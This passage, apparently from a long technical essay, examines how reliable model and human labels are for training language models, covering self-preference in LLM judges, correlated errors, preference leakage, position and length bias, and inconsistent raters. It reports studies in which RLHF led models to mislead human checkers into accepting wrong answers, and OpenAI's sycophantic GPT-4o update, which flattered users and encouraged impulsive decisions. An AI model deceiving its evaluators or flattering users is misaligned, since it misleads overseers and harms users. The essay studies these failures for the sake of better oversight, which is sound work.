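Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a substitution. They took a question on which the judge J had given a wrong answer, o_J, and a reference model had given a right one, o_R, and recorded how likely J was to vote for its own wrong answer. Then they replaced o_J with o_K, a wrong answer to the same question from another model, and asked J again. The difference is

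Δ = s_J(o_J, o_R) − s_J(o_K, o_R),

where s_J(a, b) is the probability that J votes for a over b. Averaged over the mathematics problems it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answer a 54 per cent chance and another model's wrong answer a 34 per cent chance. Self-preference therefore explains 20 points. The other 34 are poor judgement, from which anybody's mistake would have benefited.

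The table gives this and four other results. "Worse" means wrong on tasks with a checkable answer, and inferior according to other AI judges on the rest.

| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
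| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference those studies would have reported, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. That average is slightly too high because it includes judges that rated the other model's mistake above their own, which count as reductions of more than 100 per cent. Capping those reductions at 100 per cent lowers the average to roughly 85 per cent. GPT-4's result is the most surprising, because the news summaries come from the 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues.

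A real bias remained mostly in the larger models. On factual questions, it grew steadily through the Qwen2.5 series, from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 points at 72 billion. Llama-3.3-70B was still biased on facts and code but not on mathematics, so a model that shows no bias on one task may still be biased on another. Some of these estimates are uncertain. Qwen2.5-72B's figure for mathematics is based on only 20 questions, because the model got so few wrong.

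This baseline matters to a developer mainly because it helps identify the remedy for a wrong vote. The label is equally bad whatever the cause. If the judge voted out of favouritism, another judge of the same ability would fix the problem. If it lacked the ability to pick the right answer, the developer needs a more capable judge, either a person or a stronger model.

Nearly all the judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, many of them newer, on pairs of equally good answers. It treated two answers as equally good if their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. A vote counted only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. The researchers took the rate at which a judge chose its own answer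 and subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer from a third model under the same rule.

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19 per cent, against a baseline of 42 per cent. Three human experts also grouped answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones on 80 per cent of deliberately close cases, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. Still, the differences are so large, and in opposite directions, that a developer has to measure the bias of the judge in use rather than assume one and subtract it.

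The check needs only a few hundred questions with known answers, the judge's own wrong answers, and wrong answers to the same questions from one or two other models. For each question, the judge compares every wrong answer with the same correct answer, in both orders. If it picks its own wrong answers no more often than the other models' wrong answers, it has no self-preference worth correcting on that task.

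### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

In the experiments so far, judges saw the answers without authors' names. In practice, a prompt often reveals who wrote an answer, as in a request to improve "your previous answer".

Chae and colleagues separated the effect of a model's name on ratings from the effect of the text itself. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, and then rate all the selections on a seven-point scale. Every model chose from the same 200 ready-made ingredients, so a judge couldn't recognise its own prose. With no names attached, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Much of this was deserved. For example, Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers controlled for quality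 and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores, the remaining difference was 0.003 points.

The bias returned when the researchers labelled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, with half the labels false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually made them. For research proposals, the same labelling raised novelty scores and slightly lowered feasibility scores.

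*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a model was worse at telling right from wrong code when it rated its program in the same turn it wrote it. Its AUROC, the chance of rating a randomly chosen right program above a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.99 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Stating who wrote the program made little difference.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Averaged over the ten judges, the "other" label lowered scores by about 0.28 of a point compared with no label, while the "own" label raised them by about 0.15, so most of the 0.43 came from marking down work labelled as another model's. Judging story ingredients also leaves more room for opinion than judging a program that either passes its tests or fails them. Both findings support removing all hints of authorship and pasting the answers into a new conversation.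 A developer can find out whether this matters by having the judge rate a hundred answers with and without these precautions.

### Mistakes that judge and author share

A judge with no self-preference can still be useless on the most important pairs. If a model has learned the false claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will repeat the claim in its own answers and, as a judge, approve of it in answers from others.

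*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or when both were accurate.

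As judges, such models accept wrong answers that match their own and reject right answers that don't. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. This is a problem for using today's model to label a better model's answers.

Measuring shared errors takes some care, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a formula that allows for this:

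error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

"Observed" is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 80 per cent accurate would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of items by chance. If they actually match on 84 per cent, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The paper's own measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

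Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors were more like its own. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. They also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. If that trend has continued since early 2025, a second frontier model from a different developer is a less independent check than it seems.

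It is tempting to deal with this by collecting more votes. Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores for each answer, and a developer could easily average thirty. This smooths out the variation between runs but leaves the shared error where it was. Suppose k judges each have an error variance of σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of φ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while that of n independent judges would be σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

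n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Adding judges can't raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/φ, where φ is the correlation between the judges' errors. If ten samples from the same model have errors correlated at 0.8, they are worth 1.22 independent votes, and a thousand samples are worth 1.25.

A panel of different models judges better than copies of one model, though not by much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been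 independent, the majority would have been right on about 94 per cent of items, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one.

The result was similar for preference pairs. On a standard set of 1,000 pairs, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes, and their majority vote was correct 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for the best judge. A developer would need correct answers to find out which judge is best.

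*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses model panels to check product labels for online shops, found almost the same figure, with 21 judge configurations equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. That panel did outperform each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. In Kohli's panel, family made much less difference, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

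Kohli also estimated that ten people labelling the same items would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That supports paying for human labels, but the comparison favours people. The correct answer to each item was the majority verdict of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

The same problem affects other comparisons with human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a different kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. Shared training could explain this, but so could human raters following conventions missing from the rubric. When all the models' judgments differ from the human label in the same way, someone has to check whether the label is right.

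A developer can measure φ on about 200 items with trustworthy answers, which was enough for Kohli's estimates to settle. The developer can also collect wrong answers and check whether the judge approves them more often when they match the wrong answer the judge itself gave.

### Preference leakage

Models can also resemble a judge because they were trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained small student models on the answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

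The leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o's judgments give its student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini's give that student 40, the average is 50, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges. Leakage is common but does not occur with every pair of judges. For students built on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6 per cent between GPT-4o and Gemini but practically zero between GPT-4o and Llama.

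The bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the answers. The bias score was still around 20 per cent when that model had learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9 per cent when the two models came from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o, and to 2.8 per cent when the judge came from an older series in the same family.

The kind of data the student was trained on mattered even more. Training on a model's written answers gave the 23.6 per cent, whereas DPO on preference pairs labelled by the model gave 5.2 per cent. This is fairly reassuring for a developer who uses AI only for labels, but less so for one who first fine-tunes on a stronger model's answers and then uses that model as an outside judge.

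The judges could not identify their own students' answers, so they weren't favouring those answers because they recognised them. Yet a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82 per cent of the time, and rewriting the answers to remove style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini. This suggests that leakage comes mainly through tone, rhythm and formatting. The leakage score does not show which judge was right. To find out, a developer needs pairs with trusted labels, and should check whether the judge's errors favour the related model more often than they count against it.

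### Correcting one's own mistakes

Self-critique is harder for a model than choosing between two answers, because the model has to find a fault without an alternative to compare. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Tsui and colleagues that models corrected errors that came from outside but not identical errors in their own output. The latter called this a "self-correction blind spot". It implies that missing knowledge is not always the problem, since the models could fix the same mistake when it seemed to be someone else's.

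To test whether a model overlooks errors in its own replies, a developer can show it each of a set of wrong answers twice, once as its own earlier reply and once as text supplied by a user, and count the corrected answers rather than the critiques. If the model corrects many more of the errors in user-supplied text, the simple fix is to present all answers that way. If it misses the errors in both cases, rewording the prompt won't supply the missing knowledge.

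Self-refinement, or repeated rounds of critique and revision, can make a model's self-evaluation errors worse. Chae and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues (2024) found self-preference growing in such loops. Selecting the higher-scoring draft can produce some of this growth by itself. Suppose two drafts are equally good, and the judge overrates or underrates each by one point with equal probability. The judge keeps the draft with the higher score. That draft is overrated by a point in three of the four possible cases and underrated by a point in the fourth, so its average error is +0.5. Random errors would fade if the judge scored the draft afresh. But if the error comes from a stable preference, such as one for confident phrasing, the next round starts with a draft that already fits the preference and pushes it further in that direction.

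The model's own scores can't show whether its answers are improving, because they also rise when the answers merely suit the judge better. They don't always rise, though. The self-trained judge that Li, Sun and Deng studied became so strict that it rejected almost everything. The developer has to score a fixed sample by an outside criterion after each round and stop when those scores level off, regardless of the model's own scores.

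### Position and length

Position bias is the easiest systematic error to find. A judge with this bias favours the answer shown in a particular place, usually first or last. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards answer A on preference pairs, even though the prompt told them not to be influenced by order. Small models can be much more biased. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7 per cent of equally good pairs, and a designated third-party answer in both orders in another 0.7 per cent, so its labels for these pairs reflected little except position.

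The remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Chen, Wei and colleagues kept the verdict if both runs agreed, used the run that picked a winner if the other was a tie, and recorded a tie if the runs picked different winners. *Beyond the Surface* averaged the probabilities instead. If a judge gives an answer a 90 per cent chance of being better when it appears first and 40 per cent when it appears second, the average is 65 per cent, and the 50-point gap shows how strongly position affected the judgement of this pair. Averaging suits graded labels because it turns a contradiction into a weak preference. Either method doubles the cost of a model label.

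Judges tend to prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for this because their lengths stay the same. *Beyond the Surface* limited the length of the answers, which works when the developer controls how they are written. For existing pairs where the better answer is known, the developer can compare the judge's error rate when that answer is shorter with its error rate when that answer is longer. A more direct test is to pad an answer with a paragraph that only repeats what the answer already said. If the padded copy beats the original in both orders, the judge is rewarding length.

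### Remedies beyond swapping

Of the proposed remedies, longer reasoning has the most conflicting evidence. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often if they wrote out a long chain of reasoning first. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline, the results were mixed, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning. *Beyond the Surface* compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. The ordinary model overrated itself by 2.6 points, while one reasoning model did so by more (4.8 points) and the other by less (0.6). In Kohli's panel, reasoning raised the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy by almost three points.

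The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. A judge that works through a mathematics problem again may find the right answer and stop voting for wrong ones, including its own, which lowers the harmful rate. But it also votes less often for other models' wrong answers, so the difference between the two rates, which Roytburg and colleagues measure, need not change. A developer who only wants correct labels should care about the fall in errors, and reasoning is worth trying wherever an answer can be worked out. There is less reason to expect it to help with matters of taste, or when it repeats a false belief. Reasoning can also remove information about confidence, since Bai and colleagues found that written reasoning pushed their labels' probabilities close to 0 or 1.

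Changing the form of the question or the answers has moderately reduced bias. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority choice. This reduced bias by 31.5 per cent on average. In *Beyond the Surface*, a third model rewrote both answers in the same style, and the excess for a pretrained Llama with 8 billion parameters fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. However, rewriting may remove something the developer wanted to judge, such as tone.

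Li and colleagues compared five remedies for preference leakage on pairs with human labels. They measured bias as the rate of errors in favour of a model trained on GPT-4's output minus the rate of errors against it. The bias was 17.8 points with no remedy, 18.3 when the prompt warned the judge, and 15.6 when the judge reasoned in writing. Estimating the bias on a held-out set and correcting the scores accordingly worked far better, reducing it to 7.3 points.

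An outside judge removes self-preference, since none of the answers are its own. It doesn't remove leakage if the model that wrote the answers learned from that judge, and the two may still make the same mistakes. Comparing several outside judges can at least reveal each one's peculiarities. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to pull ten judges' ratings towards their consensus without human labels. Before the adjustment, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21 per cent below the other judges' average to 56 per cent above it. Afterwards the range was 15 per cent below to 4 per cent above, and the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus is only as good as the majority. If most of the ten judges favour long answers, the method will shift the others' ratings in the same direction.

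## When people's choices carry a signal and when they do not

After correcting the model's judgement as far as possible, a developer has to examine the human labels just as carefully. The independent judge in the earlier example was right on 70 per cent of pairs and added 0.077 bits to a model that was right on 80 per cent. If this judge gets tired and flips a coin on half the pairs, and nobody knows which half, their accuracy falls to 60 per cent. The information they add falls to 0.019 bits, a quarter of what it was, although the labels cost as much as before.

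### Careless choices and made-up opinions

Paid raters working at an ordinary pace may well be in that range. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 160 paid participants from Prolific choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. The study left out questions that needed specialist knowledge and excluded anyone who spent less than ten seconds on a response. When the answers appeared side by side, as in ChatGPT, people matched the original dataset's label 61.6 per cent of the time. A second layout split each answer into short claims, faded the less relevant ones and linked similar claims across the two answers. With this layout, agreement rose to 66.3 per cent, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer.

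So people missed some of the pairs because reading them took effort. It is hard to tell how many, because the experiment used only ten different pairs and the "right" label recorded what other people had preferred. A miss could therefore reflect either poor reading or a difference in taste.

Asking the same person the same question again helps to distinguish choices that carry a signal from those that do not. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse asked the same people the same policy questions months apart, and many gave answers that were close to random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but gives one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

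Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, checked whether people rate similar items consistently. In the preference dataset PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale, and in 19.9 per cent of them the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure for similar prompts was 35.7 per cent. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and zero to a reworded version of the same request.

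The researchers then sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same but the scores were far apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave nobody a reason to prefer anything. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the second, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like misreadings, and only one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

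A constructed preference still carries some signal. If a person would choose answer A three times out of four, they have a weak preference for it, which a developer can record as a graded label of 0.75. Collecting more labels doesn't help with a non-attitude, because there is no preference to measure.

These results apply better to some preference data than to others. Scoring a single answer on a 100-point scale is harder to do consistently than choosing between two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable on political neutrality, emotional support or harm, where developers are also most inclined to think they need human feedback.

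They also argue that the noise biases ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of this could come from the scale, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The reversals show that the choice of filter matters a great deal, but not which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

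### Answers that sound right

Attentive people make mistakes too, because an answer can sound better than it is. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the assertiveness of model answers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people saw.

The best-known evidence that training can exploit this weakness is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Participants had between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a reading-comprehension question or programming problem was correct. RLHF made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. Researchers who later examined the code reported serious bugs in the training set-up, and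 found no such effect after fixing the bugs in one of the experiments. The figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, though they do show how often people with only a few minutes to check an answer can accept a persuasive wrong one.

How much a human label adds depends on the model judge. A judge that can run the code it is evaluating will catch a bug that a hurried reader misses, so the reader's label adds little. If the judge was trained on such readers' preferences, both may approve the same confidently stated mistake, and their agreement will look like evidence that the answer is correct.

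Flattery is a harder case because people who choose it do like it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it praise users excessively, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

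Before release, the new model's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to check this impression. It relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Both the ratings and the warning were human feedback. The ratings were plentiful and presumably sincere, but users rate advice when they read it, before they have acted on it by, say, quitting a job or sending an angry letter. If the outside standard is whether an answer was good for the user, more such ratings would have repeated the same error. The testers' remark was vague and did not name sycophancy, since some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It was still more useful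 than the ratings because it concerned something no automatic measurement covered. It is less clear how much weight a developer should give the next such remark, because testers must sometimes dislike updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI did not publish how often that happens.

### Verdicts borrowed from a model

When a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and submits its choice, the developer pays for a human's judgement but gets a model's. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated that about 30 per cent of crowd workers used a language model when summarising a text. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants on an online research platform, and 34 per cent reported using language models to help answer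 open-ended questions.

Both figures are for writing tasks. They don't measure how common the practice is among preference raters, whose labels are single clicks that leave no text to analyse. Consulting a model saves less effort on a quick choice, but it saves a lot when the answers are long and technical, and developers pay the most for human judgement on those pairs.

The usual quality checks don't catch this copying. If, on half the pairs, the independent judge from the earlier example instead repeated the verdict of the model whose labels the developer already has, their accuracy would rise from 70 to 75 per cent, and they would look like a better rater. But the information they add would fall by about two thirds, from 0.077 to 0.027 bits, because the copied verdicts would be mixed with the real agreements and make those less convincing. If the developer could tell which labels were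 copies, only half the information would be lost.

Anchoring has a similar effect without any cheating. A person who sees the model's verdict first starts from it, looks for reasons to accept it and changes it only if something seems plainly wrong. Even help without a verdict can carry some of the model's opinion. In the claim-by-claim layout that Shi and colleagues tested, a language-model system decides which claims to emphasise. They acknowledge that any resulting bias would come from that system, and they found that people's choices varied less with the tool than without it. This is good if the tool reduced careless reading, but bad if people stopped noticing what the system had faded out. Search engines and code runners are safer aids because they provide outside evidence rather than a model's judgement.

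### What people can know that the model does not

The best reason to ask people is that they have information the model lacks, most obviously about what they wanted. Someone who asks for a short speech may need it for a funeral where half the guests don't speak English well. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) starts from the premise that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, though nobody checks how carefully they choose.

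Prolific, which sells human ratings and so has a financial interest in the result, reports that it could predict raters' choices with about 66 per cent accuracy. Three attempts to improve on this failed, including one with a language model that read both answers side by side. Prediction was easy when the winner was clear. The company attributes people's choices in close cases to things its measures could not capture, such as whether an answer fitted the person's situation or made a definite recommendation.

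Some of the third of choices that can't be predicted may reflect the private knowledge a developer wants, and some may be the kind of noise that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. A failed prediction doesn't show which, but having raters judge the same pairs again could. There is something to learn from the unpredictable choices if a rater makes them again a week later, but not if half of them flip.

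Local facts are similar. An employee knows that the company's database stores dates as text, so the elegant query in answer A will fail. A resident knows that the bridge mentioned in answer B closed last month. As with the poems about the sun, stating the fact in the prompt could often replace the label. Labels are useful when people wouldn't have thought to mention the fact until they saw an answer that got it wrong.

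Neither the model nor the user knows the result of acting on an answer until the user has run the command, cooked the recipe or sent the letter. A rating can reflect that result only if the company collects it later, perhaps after a week, when fewer people will bother to reply.

### Specialist judgement in TASTE

Specialist judgement is the hardest of these advantages to verify, because the only answer to check it against often comes from the specialists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it on AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

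The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the "right" label is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The estimate of human performance compares these labels with scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person, using one of their two scores at random for each proposal. Agreement was 77 per cent. A more usual measure, which counts only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gave 83 per cent but covered just 50 pairs.

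The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Most others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance, even though those two were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

If a human expert's errors were independent of the model's, the expert's label would add about 0.21 bits on these figures, almost three times what the independent judge added in the earlier example. The expert would be right in 69 per cent of disagreements with the model, so the developer should let the expert overrule it. People who defend human labels usually have this kind of case in mind.

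However, discussion helped only where the researcher ended up strongly confident. When Baig and colleagues compared proposals written for the same question without filtering for confidence, researchers who had not talked to each other agreed on 53 per cent of pairs before the discussions and 49 per cent afterwards, about what chance would give. For strongly confident judgements, agreement was 59 per cent before discussion and 68 per cent afterwards. Those strongly confident judgements after discussion made up 65 of 353 comparisons, and in the rest, one expert's preference gave almost no indication of another's.

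Recordings of the discussions partly explain this. In 17 per cent of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one of them didn't know of relevant earlier work. Talking can fix those problems. But more careful reading would not settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, or the 21 per cent that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

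Not all of the model's shortfall is a lack of judgement. The instructions told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs that came from different questions, and its overall score implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. This correction is free, so a developer would want to make it before paying an expert. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at low effort and 60 per cent at maximum effort.

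One reader of the *TASTE* announcement mentioned web search and doubted that either side had enough resources to give a considered opinion. More fundamentally, the labels record which proposals the researchers liked, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The ten researchers came from two organisations, so any enthusiasm they share counts as correct. A developer who cares about what works, rather than what experts endorse, should therefore not conclude from the 77 per cent that experts know more than the model.

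### Collecting choices worth paying for

A developer can avoid many of these problems through the way it collects labels. The order of the steps matters because some mistakes can't be undone. For example, a person who has seen the model's verdict can no longer judge without it.

The developer first has to choose raters who could know the answer. For a user's private wish, that means the user, and for a medical answer it means a doctor, preferably in the right specialty. Baig and colleagues recommend having experts judge only work in their own narrow areas, because even their safety researchers sometimes had to judge work outside their field. Specialists are expensive. Each researcher in TASTE spent 90 minutes scoring proposals for five questions and another 60 discussing them. That comes to about 90 hours in total, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs. A general crowd costs far less,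 and Shi and colleagues paid £6 for a half-hour session with ten comparisons. Screening a crowd by age, politics or personality is unlikely to find the reliable raters, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits explained little or none of raters' inconsistency.

Raters should judge each pair before they see any model's opinion of it, with the authors' names removed and the answers in random order. The system locks this first choice. The developer can then show raters the model's verdict and reasoning and record a second choice separately. This requires a second reading, but it preserves the independent judgement and shows how much the model changes people's choices. Some raters may also use chatbots secretly. Asking them not to and blocking copying of text are cheap measures, and evidence from Veselovsky and colleagues suggests that they remove about half of this use. Supervised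 sessions would remove more but cost much more.

Raters should see some pairs again without warning, after enough time to forget them. Repeating one pair in ten adds 10 per cent to the cost. Suppose a rater makes the same choice on 80 per cent of the repeats. If the unstable choices are coin flips, half of them will match by luck, so the rater was choosing at random on about 40 per cent of pairs. Swapping the order of the answers on some repeats reveals position bias, and rewording the prompt reveals whether the rater responds to the phrasing rather than the content. Repeats don't detect steady errors, however, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" will be perfectly consistent, as will one who always submits the same chatbot's verdict.

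Using several raters for each pair guards against one person's lapses and odd tastes. Three raters cost three times as much as one, but they are worth fewer than three independent votes if they tend to make the same mistakes. The developer should store every vote, because a two-to-one split is a graded label. If the raters are going to discuss the pair, they should vote first, because their opinions will no longer be independent once they have persuaded each other. In TASTE, discussion added two thirds to the time each researcher had spent alone, so it makes sense mainly for difficult pairs where experts might have misread something.

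A short written reason, even half a line, can show what vote counts cannot, such as whether "better" meant more accurate or more polite, and whether the rater noticed the error that should have decided the pair. Requiring a reason also slows down raters who click at random, though a chatbot can produce a plausible one in a second. Writing a reason may take longer than making the choice, so a developer on a tight budget could ask for one only when raters disagree or report low confidence. Full written critiques and edited answers take even more time, but they have separate uses in training.

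The developer should filter out inattentive raters only after all this. The simplest method is to mix in pairs with an obvious right answer. If raters must get at least eight of ten such pairs right, someone who guesses at random has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, while someone who gets each right with 95 per cent probability has an almost 99 per cent chance. A minimum reading time, like the ten seconds Shi and colleagues required, is easy to add, but inattentive raters can simply wait. Neither check is enough for questions of value, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

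Ordinary users present a special difficulty, because a company can't plant test questions in their private conversations. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones choose each about equally. Their formula is

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

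where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time, η is 0.5. With 100 choices, the standard error of that 60 per cent is about 5 points, which makes the standard error of η about 0.25, so the method needs either a long history for each user or, as in Cai and Li's version, a statistical model that pools many users.

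The 60 per cent could also come from an attentive user, if the stronger model answers that user's questions only slightly better. Cai and Li recognise that the choices alone can't distinguish the two cases, and for most of their analysis they assume μ is known and the same for everyone. The assumption is risky for a developer who wants human feedback to add information, because the filter will discard users with good reasons to prefer the weaker model's answers as careless and treat somebody who forwards a strong chatbot's verdicts as ideal.

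Any filter that scores people by their agreement with a model or with the majority carries the same danger, because human labels add information only if they sometimes differ from the model's for a good reason. It is safer to exclude people for failing questions with obvious answers or contradicting themselves on repeated questions, to set the threshold before looking at the results, and to keep the excluded labels so that someone can check what the filter removed.

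These precautions raise the cost of each pair. For 1,000 pairs with three raters each, 10 per cent repeats and 5 per cent test questions, a developer needs 3,450 labels. If the filter rejects a fifth of the labels, the developer has to buy about 4,300 to keep 3,450. At a dollar per label, which Lambert gives as the low end, each pair costs a little over four dollars, excluding the cost of collecting written reasons.

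## Written critiques and corrections from people compared with the model's own

A choice between two answers gives the developer at most one bit of information, however much the person knew when making it. The developer can't tell from the choice alone whether the person spent ten minutes tracing a false claim or disliked the tone. A written critique or an edited answer can also show where the fault lies.

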